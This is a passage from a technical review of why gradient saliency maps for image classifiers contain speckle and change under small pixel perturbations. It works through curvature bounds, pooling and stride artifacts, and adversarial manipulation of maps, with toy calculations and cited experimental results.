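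In *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) cite earlier measurements in which gradient noise increased with depth. They also write the gradient as a product of one matrix per layer, so its length is at most the product of the layers' norms. A layer's norm is the most that its weights can stretch a vector. With a norm of 1.2 in each of 50 layers, the limit is about 9,100. This limit permits large gradients but does not show that they occur, and even a large gradient may vary little between nearby inputs.

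Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, trained networks of different depths and measured how much high spatial frequency their gradient maps contained. Depth made little difference. Skip connections raised the high-frequency share slightly, and batch normalisation generally raised it a lot. In the shattered-gradients analysis, however, the two together preserve correlation between gradients. Mehrpanah and colleagues note the tension over skip connections but don't resolve it. The results are compatible because the shattered-gradients analysis concerns gradients at different inputs before training, while the frequency measurements concern neighbouring pixels within one map after training.

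### Curvature

For a smooth model, a short calculation gives the size of the change in the map. When the image changes by a small δ, each entry M_i of the plain gradient map changes by approximately its own derivatives times δ:

M_i(x + δ) − M_i(x) ≈ Σ_j (∂²S/∂x_i∂x_j) δ_j.

Collecting the second derivatives in a matrix H, the Hessian, gives

M(x + δ) − M(x) ≈ Hδ.

To the same accuracy, the score changes by

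S(x + δ) − S(x) ≈ M·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

If the pixel change δ is at right angles to the gradient map M, the first term in the change in the score is zero. If δ also has length ε and is an eigenvector of the Hessian H with eigenvalue λ, the map changes by λε and the score by λε²/2. When ε is 0.01, the change in the map is 200 times the change in the score.

A model with two pixels shows the map turning. Let

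S = x₁ + x₂ + 25(x₁ − x₂)².

The diagonal entries of H are both 50, and the off-diagonal entries are both −50. For δ = (0.01, −0.01), the gradient changes by exactly Hδ = (1, −1), because the second derivatives are constant in this example.

| Image | Score | Gradient map |
|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.50) | 1.00 | (1, 1) |
| (0.51, 0.49) | 1.01 | (2, 0) |
| (0.49, 0.51) | 1.01 | (0, 2) |
| (0.51, 0.51) | 1.02 | (1, 1) |

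The second and third images have the same score, but their maps highlight different pixels. The fourth differs from the first by as much as the second does, but its map is the same as the first's and its score changes by twice as much. In this model, the direction that disturbs the map is orthogonal to the direction that raises the score fastest. Ghorbani and colleagues compared the two directions for 1,000 small photographs and report that they can be orthogonal in a real network. Two random directions in a 3,072-dimensional space are also nearly orthogonal, so this is weaker evidence than it may seem.

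Wang and colleagues use the approximation to show that the map changes by at most the length of δ times the largest absolute eigenvalue of H. In the two-pixel model, that eigenvalue is 100 and δ has length 0.0141, so the bound is 1.41, which is exactly how far the map moves from (1, 1) to (2, 0).

The approximation fails when the curvature itself changes within the step. For f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x), the second derivative is −10,000 sin(1000x), which is zero at x = 0. The approximation at that point therefore gives no change in the slope, but the slope falls by about 20 over the next 0.003. Limiting a model's steepness is not enough to keep its map steady, because a function can have a limited slope and still curve sharply. The slope of f never exceeds 11, but its second derivative reaches 10,000. Wang and colleagues also state a bound that depends only on steepness, and functions like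 f violate it for very small steps.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) give a geometric explanation in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*. All images with the same score form a surface in the space of images, and the gradient is perpendicular to that surface, much as the steepest direction on a hill is perpendicular to the contour lines. The gradient map therefore keeps the same direction along a flat part of the surface but changes direction around a tight bend. They prove that when the maps are scaled to length 1, the change between two images on the surface is at most the surface's largest curvature times the distance travelled along it. That distance can be much longer than the straight line between the images, so nearly identical images may have very different maps.

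For ReLU networks, the Hessian of the raw score is zero inside each region and undefined at the boundaries, so Hδ misses the jumps altogether. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore replace the ReLU in their analysis with softplus, a rounded version:

softplus(z) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz)).

The second derivative of softplus peaks at β/4, where z = 0, so the bend is gentle when β is small and approaches a ReLU's sharp corner as β grows. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) likewise relates the curvature of a whole network to that of its activation functions, such as ReLU or softplus. The bound of Dombrowski and colleagues on the change in the map is proportional to β, so it grows without limit as softplus approaches a ReLU, even though two maps of length 1 can differ by at most 2. The bound therefore guarantees a steady map when β is small, but it doesn't show that the map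 is unsteady when β is large.

*Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) derives the Hessian of a ReLU network's loss, the measure of error that training reduces. When the network is confident and there are many classes, this Hessian has rank one, and its only direction is parallel to the gradient. A small change to the image within one linear region can then change the gradient's length but not its direction. The raw scores are linear within a region, so this curvature comes from the softmax step. The Hessian doesn't describe how the gradient changes when the image crosses into another region, so this result doesn't guarantee stable saliency maps.

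Large images make matters worse. Ghorbani and colleagues consider S = g(w·x), a weighted sum of the pixels followed by a curved function g. The relative change in each pixel's saliency is

(w·δ) g″(w·x) / g′(w·x).

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If w has length 1 and entries of equal size, changing each number by ε, with the same sign as its weight, changes w·x by 388ε. With random signs, the change is typically only about ε. Many individually invisible changes can therefore add up, but only if they are coordinated. In this model, though, every pixel's saliency changes by the same proportion, so the map gets brighter or darker but the ranking of pixels stays the same. The ranking can change only if the model has at least two weighted sums that respond to different pixels, as in the two-pixel example.

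### From rough functions to speckled maps

These results concern how the gradient changes from one image to another, so they don't prove that a map will contain speckle. A map can be very unstable without any speckle, as in the toy model that uses only the mean brightness of each half of the image.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues try to close this gap with a theorem. They argue that when neighbouring pixels in images tend to be similar, a network with more high-frequency content in input space also has gradient maps with more high spatial frequencies. Their proof replaces the network with a kernel model, which scores an image by its similarity to training images. Theory suggests that for ReLU networks this similarity has a sharp peak, like e^(−|d|), where d is the difference between two inputs.

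If we plot the brightness along one row of the image and along the same row of a training image, d changes sign where the two curves cross. At that point, the derivative of e^(−|d|) abruptly changes sign too. The gradient therefore jumps between neighbouring pixels, and such jumps contain high spatial frequencies. The derivative of a function with a rounded peak, such as e^(−d²), passes smoothly through zero, so the gradient changes gradually along the row.

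The proof considers a single training image and approximates the difference between the curves by a straight line near the crossing. It also assumes that the features a network learns vary smoothly across the picture, which Mehrpanah and colleagues say nobody has proved, and it leaves out sharp edges, which are common in photographs. The proof also depends on applying the kernel to each pixel's difference separately. If d were instead the distance between whole images, the gradient would be proportional to the difference between the two images and would not jump where the curves cross.

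The experiments support the link in some networks. In convolutional networks trained on a small set of photographs, replacing ReLU with a soft version of softplus lowered the average spatial frequency of the gradient map from 0.390 to 0.202, in the same scaled units. In a vision transformer, the average was slightly higher for GELU, a smooth activation function, than for ReLU (0.248 against 0.239). Mehrpanah and colleagues suggest that transformers may correspond to a different kind of kernel.

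Even where the speckle comes from a rough function, it may still describe the model accurately. Ghorbani and colleagues stress that a gradient map correctly gives the network's sensitivity both before and after a small change to the image, and they attribute the difference between the maps to the network itself. Whether the map is useful depends on the size of the change the user has in mind. For f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x), the slope at x = 0 is 11, which applies only to very small changes in x, while the overall trend across larger changes has a slope of 1.

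| Increase in x from 0 | Actual change in f | Estimate from slope 11 | Estimate from slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | 0.0001 |
| 0.0039 (one brightness level) | −0.0031 | 0.0431 | 0.0039 |
| 0.1 | 0.0949 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

The true derivative gives the better estimate only for changes smaller than an ordinary digital image can record. For a change of one brightness level, both estimates have the wrong sign. For a large change, the trend gives a close estimate, while the derivative is wrong by a factor of more than ten. A user who wants to know what happens when an object gets visibly brighter could reasonably treat the ripple as noise, but someone studying invisible attacks on the model could not. The formula also can't show whether a ripple in a trained classifier is an accident of its architecture or a response to fine texture that helps identify the class.

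## Measurements inside networks: where the speckle comes from

Researchers have tested whether the fine ripples are an artifact of architecture by measuring the gradient layer by layer, swapping one kind of layer for another, and repeating the measurements in networks with random weights, which cannot have learned to use any texture. In convolutional networks, much of the gradient's high-spatial-frequency content comes from the layers that shrink the feature maps.

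### Uneven coverage by strided filters

Take a filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time along a row. It covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7, so it visits pixels 3 and 5 twice but pixels 2, 4 and 6 only once. On the backward pass, each output sends gradient to every pixel it covered. If all the weights and all the output gradients are 1, the gradient along the row is 1, 2, 1, 2 and so on. In two dimensions, the counts for rows and columns multiply:

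| | Column covered once | Column covered twice |
|---|---|---|
| Row covered once | 1 | 2 |
| Row covered twice | 2 | 4 |

This block of four repeats across the image, so a quarter of the pixels get four times as much gradient as another quarter, whatever the picture shows.

Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, gave this account for networks that generate images, where the same arithmetic produces visible checkerboards. They pointed out that the backward pass of a convolution is a deconvolution, so a classifier can end up far more sensitive to some pixels than to others "for no good reason". Stacking layers can make the pattern worse. With two such layers and all weights equal to 1, the gradient along a row is 1, 3, 2, 3, repeating every four pixels, and in two dimensions the largest value is nine times the smallest.

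Coverage is uneven whenever the filter width is not a multiple of the stride, but the weights can compensate. In the three-pixel example, the gradient is even if the middle weight equals the sum of the outer two, as in (1, 2, 1). Odena and colleagues report that image-generating networks have difficulty learning such a balance, although their training penalises visible patterns. Ordinary classifier training puts less pressure on the weights to balance, because it rewards correct answers regardless of the gradient at the pixels.

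Even coverage doesn't guarantee an even gradient either. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives the example of a two-by-two filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 and a stride of two. The filter covers each pixel once, but one pixel in each two-by-two block gets a gradient of −1 and the other three get 1. A map of magnitudes would hide this pattern, because all the magnitudes are 1, but it would still show the pattern from a filter with weights 3, 1, 1 and 1.

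Odena and colleagues also saw the effect in working networks. They trained image generators using gradients from a second network that evaluated the images. When the second network's first layer had a stride of two, the generated images contained a strong pattern that repeated every two pixels. With an ordinary first layer, the pattern was very mild. In another test, they used gradients to alter a picture step by step, and moving the picture relative to the network between steps cancelled part of the pattern. The checkerboard is therefore fixed to the pixel grid rather than the photograph. If the photograph moves by one pixel, the pattern stays where it is, so a saliency map that contains it cannot be fully equivariant.

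While designing images that strongly activate a chosen part of a network, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (*Feature Visualization*, 2017) found checkerboard patterns in the gradient magnitudes at each strided convolution or pooling layer. They said they did not fully understand why the high-frequency patterns form.

### Max pooling

Suppose a two-by-two block holds the values 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8 and receives a gradient of 1 from the layer above. Average pooling passes 0.25 to each position. Max pooling passes the full gradient to the position holding 0.9 and nothing to the others, even though 0.8 is almost as large. The single bright pixel left by max pooling contains all spatial frequencies in equal strength, while the uniform block left by average pooling contains none of the very highest. The position of the maximum depends on the image, so the bright pixels are irregularly spaced. Odena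 and colleagues had noticed such a disorganised pattern alongside the checkerboard and suspected that max pooling caused it.

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) tested this suspicion in *Saliency Strikes Back*. They first compared methods by averaging the strength of each spatial frequency over the maps of 1,000 images, using ResNet50V2, a 50-layer residual network. Gradient-based maps contained more high frequencies than maps from methods that use only the model's output, for instance by covering parts of the image. Grad-CAM lay in between. Part of this difference comes from the methods themselves. A method that covers a whole patch at a time gives neighbouring pixels similar scores, so its maps can contain little speckle, regardless of the model.

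They then traced the gradient back from the score to the pixels and measured its spectrum at every layer. High-frequency power jumped at each max-pooling step between blocks of layers and stayed roughly level within the blocks. An untrained network of the same design showed a similar profile, so training did not create the jumps. Replacing max pooling with average pooling clearly reduced the gradient's high-frequency power.

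The jumps are weaker evidence than they seem because they occur exactly where the feature maps change size, and Muzellec and colleagues warn that their measure can't be compared between sizes. Comparing two networks at the same layer avoids that problem, but the average-pooling version of ResNet50V2 also replaced the strided convolutions, so the drop reflects both changes. Some high frequencies remained even after both changes.

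The older network VGG16 allows a cleaner comparison because it shrinks its feature maps only by max pooling. High-frequency power again rose at each max-pooling layer, and the convolutions in between smoothed the gradient. Average pooling left less high-frequency power than the convolutions did. Max pooling with a stride of one, which does not shrink the feature map, added less high-frequency power than max pooling with a stride of two, but increasing the stride from two to four made little further difference. The added high-frequency power therefore comes from the combination of keeping only the maximum value and skipping positions.

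Muzellec and colleagues regard the high frequencies as noise and remove them with a low-pass filter. To support this, they tested how well the gradient predicts the score after a small change to the image. The predictions stayed almost as accurate without the high frequencies but got clearly worse when the researchers shuffled the gradient or set it to zero. However, a test that uses smooth changes can't show whether the model responds to fine detail. For example, if every pixel gets brighter by the same amount, the prediction depends only on the sum of the gradient, which a low-pass filter preserves.

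An untrained network can also produce maps with recognisable shapes. Adebayo and colleagues computed maps for a model that sums the outputs of a single layer of random filters, and the maps looked like edge drawings. Where the image has even brightness, neighbouring ReLUs are all on or all off, so the gradient is constant there and changes only near edges. The architecture alone can therefore produce both the speckle and the outline that makes a speckled map look meaningful.

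### Irrelevant features that pass through ReLUs

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) hypothesize in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* that the maps are noisy because networks do not filter out irrelevant features during the forward pass. A ReLU lets through any positive signal, whether or not it helps to identify the class, and the gradient returns along the same path.

In their first test, Kim and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They replaced a 10 by 10 pixel corner of every training image with random values and trained a network on the result. Its accuracy barely changed, but its saliency maps were not zero in the corner. They conclude that the maps can be untruthful, but this doesn't follow. A gradient measures how the network responds to changes in the corner, and the network may respond even though the corner carries no information about the class.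 In the quantitative version of the test, every image had the same random patch, so training didn't teach the network to ignore changes there. Altering the patch and recording the score would test directly whether the network responds to it.

Their second test is more informative about the hypothesis. For 100 images, they switched off internal activations from either the object or the background, a few at a time in random order. Losing object activations reduced the network's lead for the correct class much more than losing background activations. Yet in the feature maps, the network seemed to keep both kinds of feature about equally often. They did not measure how often, so this half of the argument relies on visual inspection.

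They also traced gradients through Inception V4, a larger network, and saw faint background values near the output grow on the way back to the input pixels. They attribute this growth to repeated multiplication, but multiplication also enlarges the gradient on the object, so it doesn't by itself explain why the background catches up.

The proposed remedy, Rectified Gradient (RectGrad), discards weak signals at every ReLU. It multiplies each ReLU's output a by the gradient R from the layer above and passes R on only if a·R exceeds a threshold τ. For example, four ReLUs with outputs (2, 0, 3, 1) and incoming gradients (0.4, 1.1, −0.5, 0.2) give the products (0.8, 0, −1.5, 0.2).

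| Rule | Gradient passed down |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (0.4, 0, −0.5, 0.2) |
| RectGrad, τ = 0 (same as guided backpropagation) | (0.4, 0, 0, 0.2) |
| RectGrad, τ = 0.5 | (0.4, 0, 0, 0) |

In practice, τ is a percentile of the products in each layer, typically the 98th, so only about 2 percent of the units pass anything on. At the end, RectGrad multiplies the result by the image and drops negative values.

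Kim and colleagues checked whether the remaining pixels matter by blanking out the highest-scoring pixels in all the images, training new networks on the altered images and measuring the networks' accuracy. They also did the reverse, keeping only the highest-scoring pixels. Lower scores are better in both columns below.

| Method | Remove and retrain | Keep and retrain |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of pixels | 0.556 | 0.444 |
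| Plain gradient | 0.557 | 0.446 |
| Input times gradient | 0.541 | 0.418 |
| RectGrad | 0.539 | 0.338 |

The plain gradient did no better than chance. RectGrad's advantage is large only in the second column, which suggests that it is mainly good at identifying pixels a network can do without. The result doesn't confirm the hypothesis about ReLUs, because a rule that discards most of the gradient would produce a cleaner map whatever caused the noise. An optional version of RectGrad also shares the gradient within each max-pooling window instead of giving it all to the largest activation. This version put the least attribution on the random corner, which also fits the pooling explanation.

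### Networks that differ only by chance

Speckle also depends on a network's random initial weights and the random order of its training images. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies of ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, on photographs from ten classes. Each copy classified between 87.4 and 89.1 percent of the test photographs correctly. For each photograph, the researchers averaged the 30 saliency maps and divided the length of the average map by the length of the map of standard deviations. A ratio below 1 means that the differences between the networks' maps outweigh what the maps have in common.

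This signal-to-noise ratio was between 0.44 and 0.59 for plain gradients across three network designs and two sets of images. If the ratio is s, the cosine similarity between the maps of two of the networks should be about s²/(1 + s²). The table applies this formula to ResNet18. SHAP and LIME estimate importance from many altered versions of the input.

| Method | Signal-to-noise ratio | Approximate cosine similarity |
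|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Plain gradient | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| SmoothGrad on top of integrated gradients | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 2.36 | 0.85 |

Smoothing one network's map evidently does little to make it agree with another's. Grad-CAM maps agree much more across networks, partly because they never contain negative values, so any two of them share a positive average.

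To find out which design choices matter, Woerl and colleagues trained many small networks on pictures of clothing. Widening the layers raised the ratio, roughly with the square root of the width, and adding layers lowered it. Adding either ReLUs or max pooling to a purely linear network also lowered it sharply. The ReLU's corner is probably not the cause, because VGG19 networks with a smooth activation function gave similar results. Starting 18-layer networks from the same weights raised the ratio only from 0.69 to 0.83, so the random order of the training images also has a considerable effect.

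Averaging the maps of n networks raises the ratio by a factor of √n. With 30 networks, the plain gradient's ratio rises from 0.59 to about 3.2, and two such averages would have a cosine similarity of about 0.91. But the average keeps whatever all the networks have in common, which may include a checkerboard pattern caused by a shared stride. Like the plain gradient, it also misses saturated features.

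Whether the removed part is noise depends on what the map is for. Woerl and colleagues want to learn about the data, for instance which features of a tissue sample predict how a tumour will respond to treatment, so a quirk of one network is a nuisance to them. A hospital that wants to know why its own classifier flagged a scan needs a map that includes that classifier's quirks, and an average over 30 other networks could hide what the hospital is looking for.

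### Patch grids and attention in vision transformers

Many vision transformers have no max pooling, but they convert patches of 16 by 16 pixels into lists of numbers, which is the same operation as applying filters 16 pixels wide with a stride of 16. Each pixel belongs to one patch, so coverage is even, but all patches share the same filters. If the gradients arriving at two patches are similar, the same texture appears in both, and the map shows a grid that repeats every 16 pixels.

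*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) compares ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, with two residual networks and reports a grid pattern in the transformer's gradient-based maps. It attributes the grid to the patches into which the transformer divides the image, and adds that attributions often look uniform within each patch. Dividing the image into patches does not by itself make attributions uniform. Each colour patch in ViT-B/16 contains 768 numbers and is represented by a list of 768 numbers, which leaves room for a different gradient at every pixel. Any uniformity must come from the learned filters or from the way the map combines colours.

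Attention, the mechanism by which patches exchange information, adds another source of variation. Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, describe each layer as a set of weights that depends on the image and multiplies it. The derivative then has two parts, the weights themselves and the rate at which the weights change. A one-number example is F(x) = a(x)·x with a(x) = 1 + 0.01 sin(1000x), which gives

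F′(x) = a(x) + x·a′(x).

Near x = 0.5, the first term stays between 0.99 and 1.01, while the second swings between about −5 and 5. The weights are almost constant, but their rate of change dominates the gradient. Wróbel and colleagues find that discarding the second part still leaves grid-like patterns from the patches and the attention. They show these patterns only in example maps, and they do not measure how much of a trained transformer's speckle comes from each part.

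Some Grad-CAM maps show a different grid, made of square blocks. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, traced the blocks to a final feature map of only 7 by 7 cells, which the software enlarges 32 times. The blocks appear with Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows, but also with designs that lack its shifting windows. The team also noticed a finer texture aligned with the windows in Swin's plain gradient maps, but did not measure it.

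### From one architecture to another

The counting argument holds for any network that contains that layer, but the amount of speckle measured in one network doesn't necessarily apply to another. Muzellec and colleagues found that filtering out high frequencies raised a faithfulness score for the plain gradient from 0.18 to 0.28 on ResNet50V2, but only from 0.09 to 0.10 on a vision transformer. They suggest that a different phenomenon may occur in transformers.

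Nishankar and colleagues compared eight networks on 1,000 images. They scored each saliency map by its largest change across three small random perturbations, so a lower score means a more stable map.

| Network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| PVT-v2 (transformer, reduced attention) | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Swin-B (transformer, local windows) | 1.24 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
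| ViT-B/16 (transformer, global attention) | 2.69 | 0.70 | 17.18 |

Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, divides by a quantity that can approach zero when every patch attends to every other patch. A few extreme images dominate its average on ViT-B/16, but in a rerun on 100 images its median was 2.0, still about ten times the median for ResNet-50.

Across eleven methods, the rank correlation of stability scores between ResNet-50 and PVT-v2 is 0.93, so a method that is stable on one is usually stable on the other. Between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 it is −0.14. That figure is rough, because the rerun gave Grad-CAM a score of 0.27 on ViT-B/16 instead of 1.94, which would change the correlation to 0.08. With either value, the ranking on ResNet-50 is almost useless for predicting the ranking on ViT-B/16. The networks also differ in size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of attention, but even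 though PVT-v2 and ViT-B/16 are both transformers, a method's stability on one is a poor predictor of its stability on the other.

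## Experiments with invisible pixel changes: random noise and worst-case search

The best-known experiments with random noise and worst-case searches date from 2017 to 2020 and used convolutional networks that are now old, so their numbers are mainly of historical interest. Tests from 2025 and 2026 provide newer figures and give reason to doubt some of the older interpretations.

Smilkov and colleagues added a single draw of Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01, to a photograph and generated a series of images along the straight line between the original and the noisy copy. The two photographs look the same to a person, and the network classified every image along the line correctly. For each image, the researchers recorded the derivatives for one pixel's red, green and blue values. They divided these by the largest derivative in the whole map so that a large relative change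 in a tiny derivative, which would be invisible in a heat map, would not look important. Even after this division, the three values fluctuated sharply along the line.

The measurement covers one pixel in one photograph, so it shows that such swings occur but not how common they are. Smilkov and colleagues suspect that the swings are essentially meaningless, but they acknowledge that scattered pixels may be central to the network's decision. The plot would look the same in either case.

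### Local Lipschitz and max-sensitivity

To get a number for a whole map, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, compare the change in the map with the change in the image. Their local Lipschitz measure is

L(x) = max ‖M(y) − M(x)‖ / ‖y − x‖,

where the maximum covers all images y within a small distance r of x. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, leave out the division and call the result max-sensitivity:

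MaxSens(x) = max ‖M(y) − M(x)‖, again for all y within distance r of x.

The difference between local Lipschitz values and max-sensitivity matters for ReLU networks, whose gradients jump. In the two-pixel model S = x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂), the map jumps from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a change of size 1.41, at the boundary where the pixels are equal. An image with brightness levels of 128 and 127 out of 255 is only about 0.0028 from that boundary, so its local Lipschitz value is about 510. If the pixels differed by only a tenth of a level, the value would be about 5,100. Max-sensitivity is 1.41 in both cases, provided that the search radius r is large enough to reach the boundary. A very large Lipschitz value may therefore mean only that the image is close to a boundary.

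Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested seven methods on a network that reads handwritten digits. When they added random noise to a digit, the network's confidence barely changed but the maps varied considerably. They then searched for the largest Lipschitz ratio around each of 100 digits. All the methods were sensitive, and LIME was the most sensitive. Part of LIME's score may come from its own randomness, because running it twice on the same image with different random seeds can give different maps.

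They also ran the search on a few larger photographs, since the calculation was too slow for a full dataset. In their example, a residual network gave the label "bull mastiff" a probability of 0.7308 before the change and 0.7307 after it. The two photographs looked almost identical, but their plain gradient maps were very different.

Max-sensitivity is easier to estimate. Yeh and colleagues try random images within the allowed distance and keep the largest change. Although the formula describes a worst case, an estimate from a few random samples tests the effect of random noise, because such samples rarely come close to the most damaging direction in a space with 150,000 dimensions. The comparison of eight networks by Nishankar and colleagues has this limitation, since it uses three samples per image.

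*Playing the network backward* (2026) reports both the largest and the average change for 200 images under uniform noise of size 0.2:

| Method | Largest change | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.45 | 1.07 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.20 | 0.95 |
| SmoothGrad, 10 percent noise | 0.73 | 0.59 |

If these changes are measured relative to the length of the original map, as is common, two unrelated maps of equal length would score 1.41. On that scale, even the average change in the plain gradient map is large. SmoothGrad scores lower partly because its maps are already averages over noisy copies of the image.

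A constant map gets a perfect max-sensitivity of zero, so Yeh and colleagues pair the measure with infidelity, the average squared error when the map is used to predict how the score responds to larger changes. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), smoothing a map lowers its max-sensitivity and, under certain conditions, does not worsen its infidelity. However, a smoothed map describes the model's average behaviour around an image and may describe its behaviour at that exact image less well.

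### Noise on ordinary and adversarially trained networks

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, compared two ordinary networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, with adversarially trained versions of each. They used 1,735 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, that all four networks classified correctly. For each photograph they computed the plain gradient map before and after adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

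The average rank correlation between maps made before and after the noise was about 36 times higher for the adversarially trained networks than for the ordinary ones. Since a correlation cannot exceed 1, the ordinary networks' average was at most about 0.028 (1/36), so their pixel rankings before and after the noise were almost unrelated. The factor of 36 is less informative than this, because dividing by a number near zero can give a very large ratio. The adversarially trained networks' maps also changed less by SSIM and by a measure that compares the directions of edges in the maps.

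This noise is visible. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of 0.1 is about 25 of the 255 steps, or ten times the noise that Smilkov and colleagues used. The result shows how maps respond to a grainy photograph and probably overstates their response to invisible changes. The steadier networks, which had adversarial training, were also less accurate. GoogLeNet's accuracy was 50.9 percent with adversarial training and 68.9 percent without it, and ResNet-50's was 56.3 percent with it and 75.6 percent without it.

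### A constant added to every input value

In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) added a constant to every input value and adjusted the network's first layer to cancel it. Each photograph's score stayed the same, but the maps from some methods changed, according to Dombrowski and colleagues' summary of the result.

If m is the constant, the adjusted network computes S′(x) = S(x − m). By the chain rule, its gradient at x + m equals the original network's gradient at x, so the plain gradient map and SmoothGrad stay the same. Input times gradient changes because it now multiplies the gradient by x + m instead of x.

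For example, the score S = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5x₃ + 0x₄ + 1 is 3.5 for the image (0.8, 0.1, 0.6, 1.0), and input times gradient gives (2.4, −0.2, 0.3, 0). Adding 1 to every pixel and lowering the constant term to −0.5 leaves the score at 3.5, but the map becomes (5.4, −2.2, 0.8, 0). The second pixel now has a larger magnitude than the third, although the picture and the classification have not changed.

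Integrated gradients depends on its baseline. The map stays the same if the experimenter also adds the constant to the baseline, but changes if the baseline remains at zero. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola likewise remark that Kindermans and colleagues found many methods very sensitive to the choice of reference point.

Researchers call the added constant a "shift", but it changes the pixel values without moving the picture. The unchanged gradient map in this test therefore does not show that the map will follow an object that moves by one pixel.

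### Searches for the most damaging change

Ghorbani and colleagues ran the first well-known search for pixel changes that leave an image looking the same and keep the network's predicted label, but produce a very different saliency map. They tested SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network from 2016, on 512 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly, and also tested a network they had trained on CIFAR-10. They examined the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that compares the network's internal activations with those for a reference image.

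The search had three versions, each with a different aim:

- Reduce the saliency of the pixels that were brightest in the original map.
- Move the map's centre of mass as far as possible.
- Concentrate saliency in a region chosen in advance.

The researchers used the same limits on each pixel's change for the searches and for a random baseline.

When each pixel could change by at most 8 steps out of 255, random changes alone pushed more than 70 percent of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels out of the top 1,000 for all three methods.

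The first two searches lowered both top-1,000 overlap and rank correlation much further than random changes did, without significantly changing the network's confidence. They did about equally well on these two measures, but the centre-of-mass search changed the appearance of the maps most. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to disturb. In one example of the third search, the network labelled a photograph "trailer truck" both before and after the change, but the saliency moved from the truck to a cloud above it. Ghorbani and colleagues give no average for this search because somebody has to choose a region for each photograph.

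Ghorbani and colleagues found that random changes disturbed small pockets of the map but did not substantially alter its overall shape, as in the example of redrawn dots, where two maps show the same figure despite sharing almost no pixels. The searches, however, could move the figure itself. The movement of the centre of mass distinguishes between these outcomes, which low top-k overlap does not, and it matched the visible changes best.

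The smaller CIFAR-10 images were harder to attack. Ghorbani and colleagues see this as support for their argument that more input dimensions make maps more fragile. But the experiments on the two datasets used different networks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of image size.

### Maps made to match a chosen picture

Dombrowski and colleagues went further and searched for pixel changes that would bring an image's saliency map close to a chosen target while keeping the network's output the same. In one example, they gave a photograph of a dog the saliency map of a cat. In another, the map displayed a sentence stating that it had been manipulated.

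They tested six methods on VGG-16, including the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, using 100 randomly selected images for each method. The network classified every altered image as before, and its output typically changed by about 0.001. The altered photographs closely resembled the originals, while their maps closely resembled the targets. Results were comparable on three other networks. Ghorbani and colleagues had shown that a search can disrupt a map, but these experimenters could choose almost everything the map displayed.

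Dombrowski and colleagues attribute the map's sensitivity to small pixel changes to sharp curvature in the surface formed by images that share a score. To reduce this curvature, they compute the map from a copy of the network that replaces every ReLU with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, and leave the classifier itself unchanged. Softplus has a parameter, β, that controls how closely it follows ReLU, and a value around 1 worked well in practice.

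The two-pixel score S = x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂) shows both the benefit and the drawback. The table gives the gradient map for three images, with brightness levels out of 255.

| Function used for the map | Image (128, 127) | Image (127, 128) | Image (255, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Softplus, β = 100 | (0.60, 0.40) | (0.40, 0.60) | (1.00, 0.00) |
| Softplus, β = 1 | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.73, 0.27) |

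With β = 1, swapping two nearly equal pixels no longer visibly changes the map. But in the last image the second pixel gets 27 percent of the saliency, even though small changes to it have no effect on the real score. With β = 100, the map of the last image is right, but some of the jump between the first two maps remains.

In the experiments, either lowering β or adding more noise in SmoothGrad turned the manipulated maps back into something close to the originals. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that, for a single ReLU, the softplus map equals the average gradient over infinitely many noisy copies whose noise roughly follows a bell curve. For deeper networks, they observed only that the two kinds of map look similar. Softplus takes less computation because it needs just one forward and one backward pass through the network, while SmoothGrad needs one of each for every noisy copy, typically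 10 to 50.

An attacker who knows about the smoothing can search for pixel changes that alter the smoothed map instead. When Dombrowski and colleagues tried this, both remedies were much more robust than the unsmoothed methods. They also noticed that with a small β, gradient maps start to resemble those of guided backpropagation, so a small β changes what the map shows as well as how stable it is.

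### Near misses in top-k overlap

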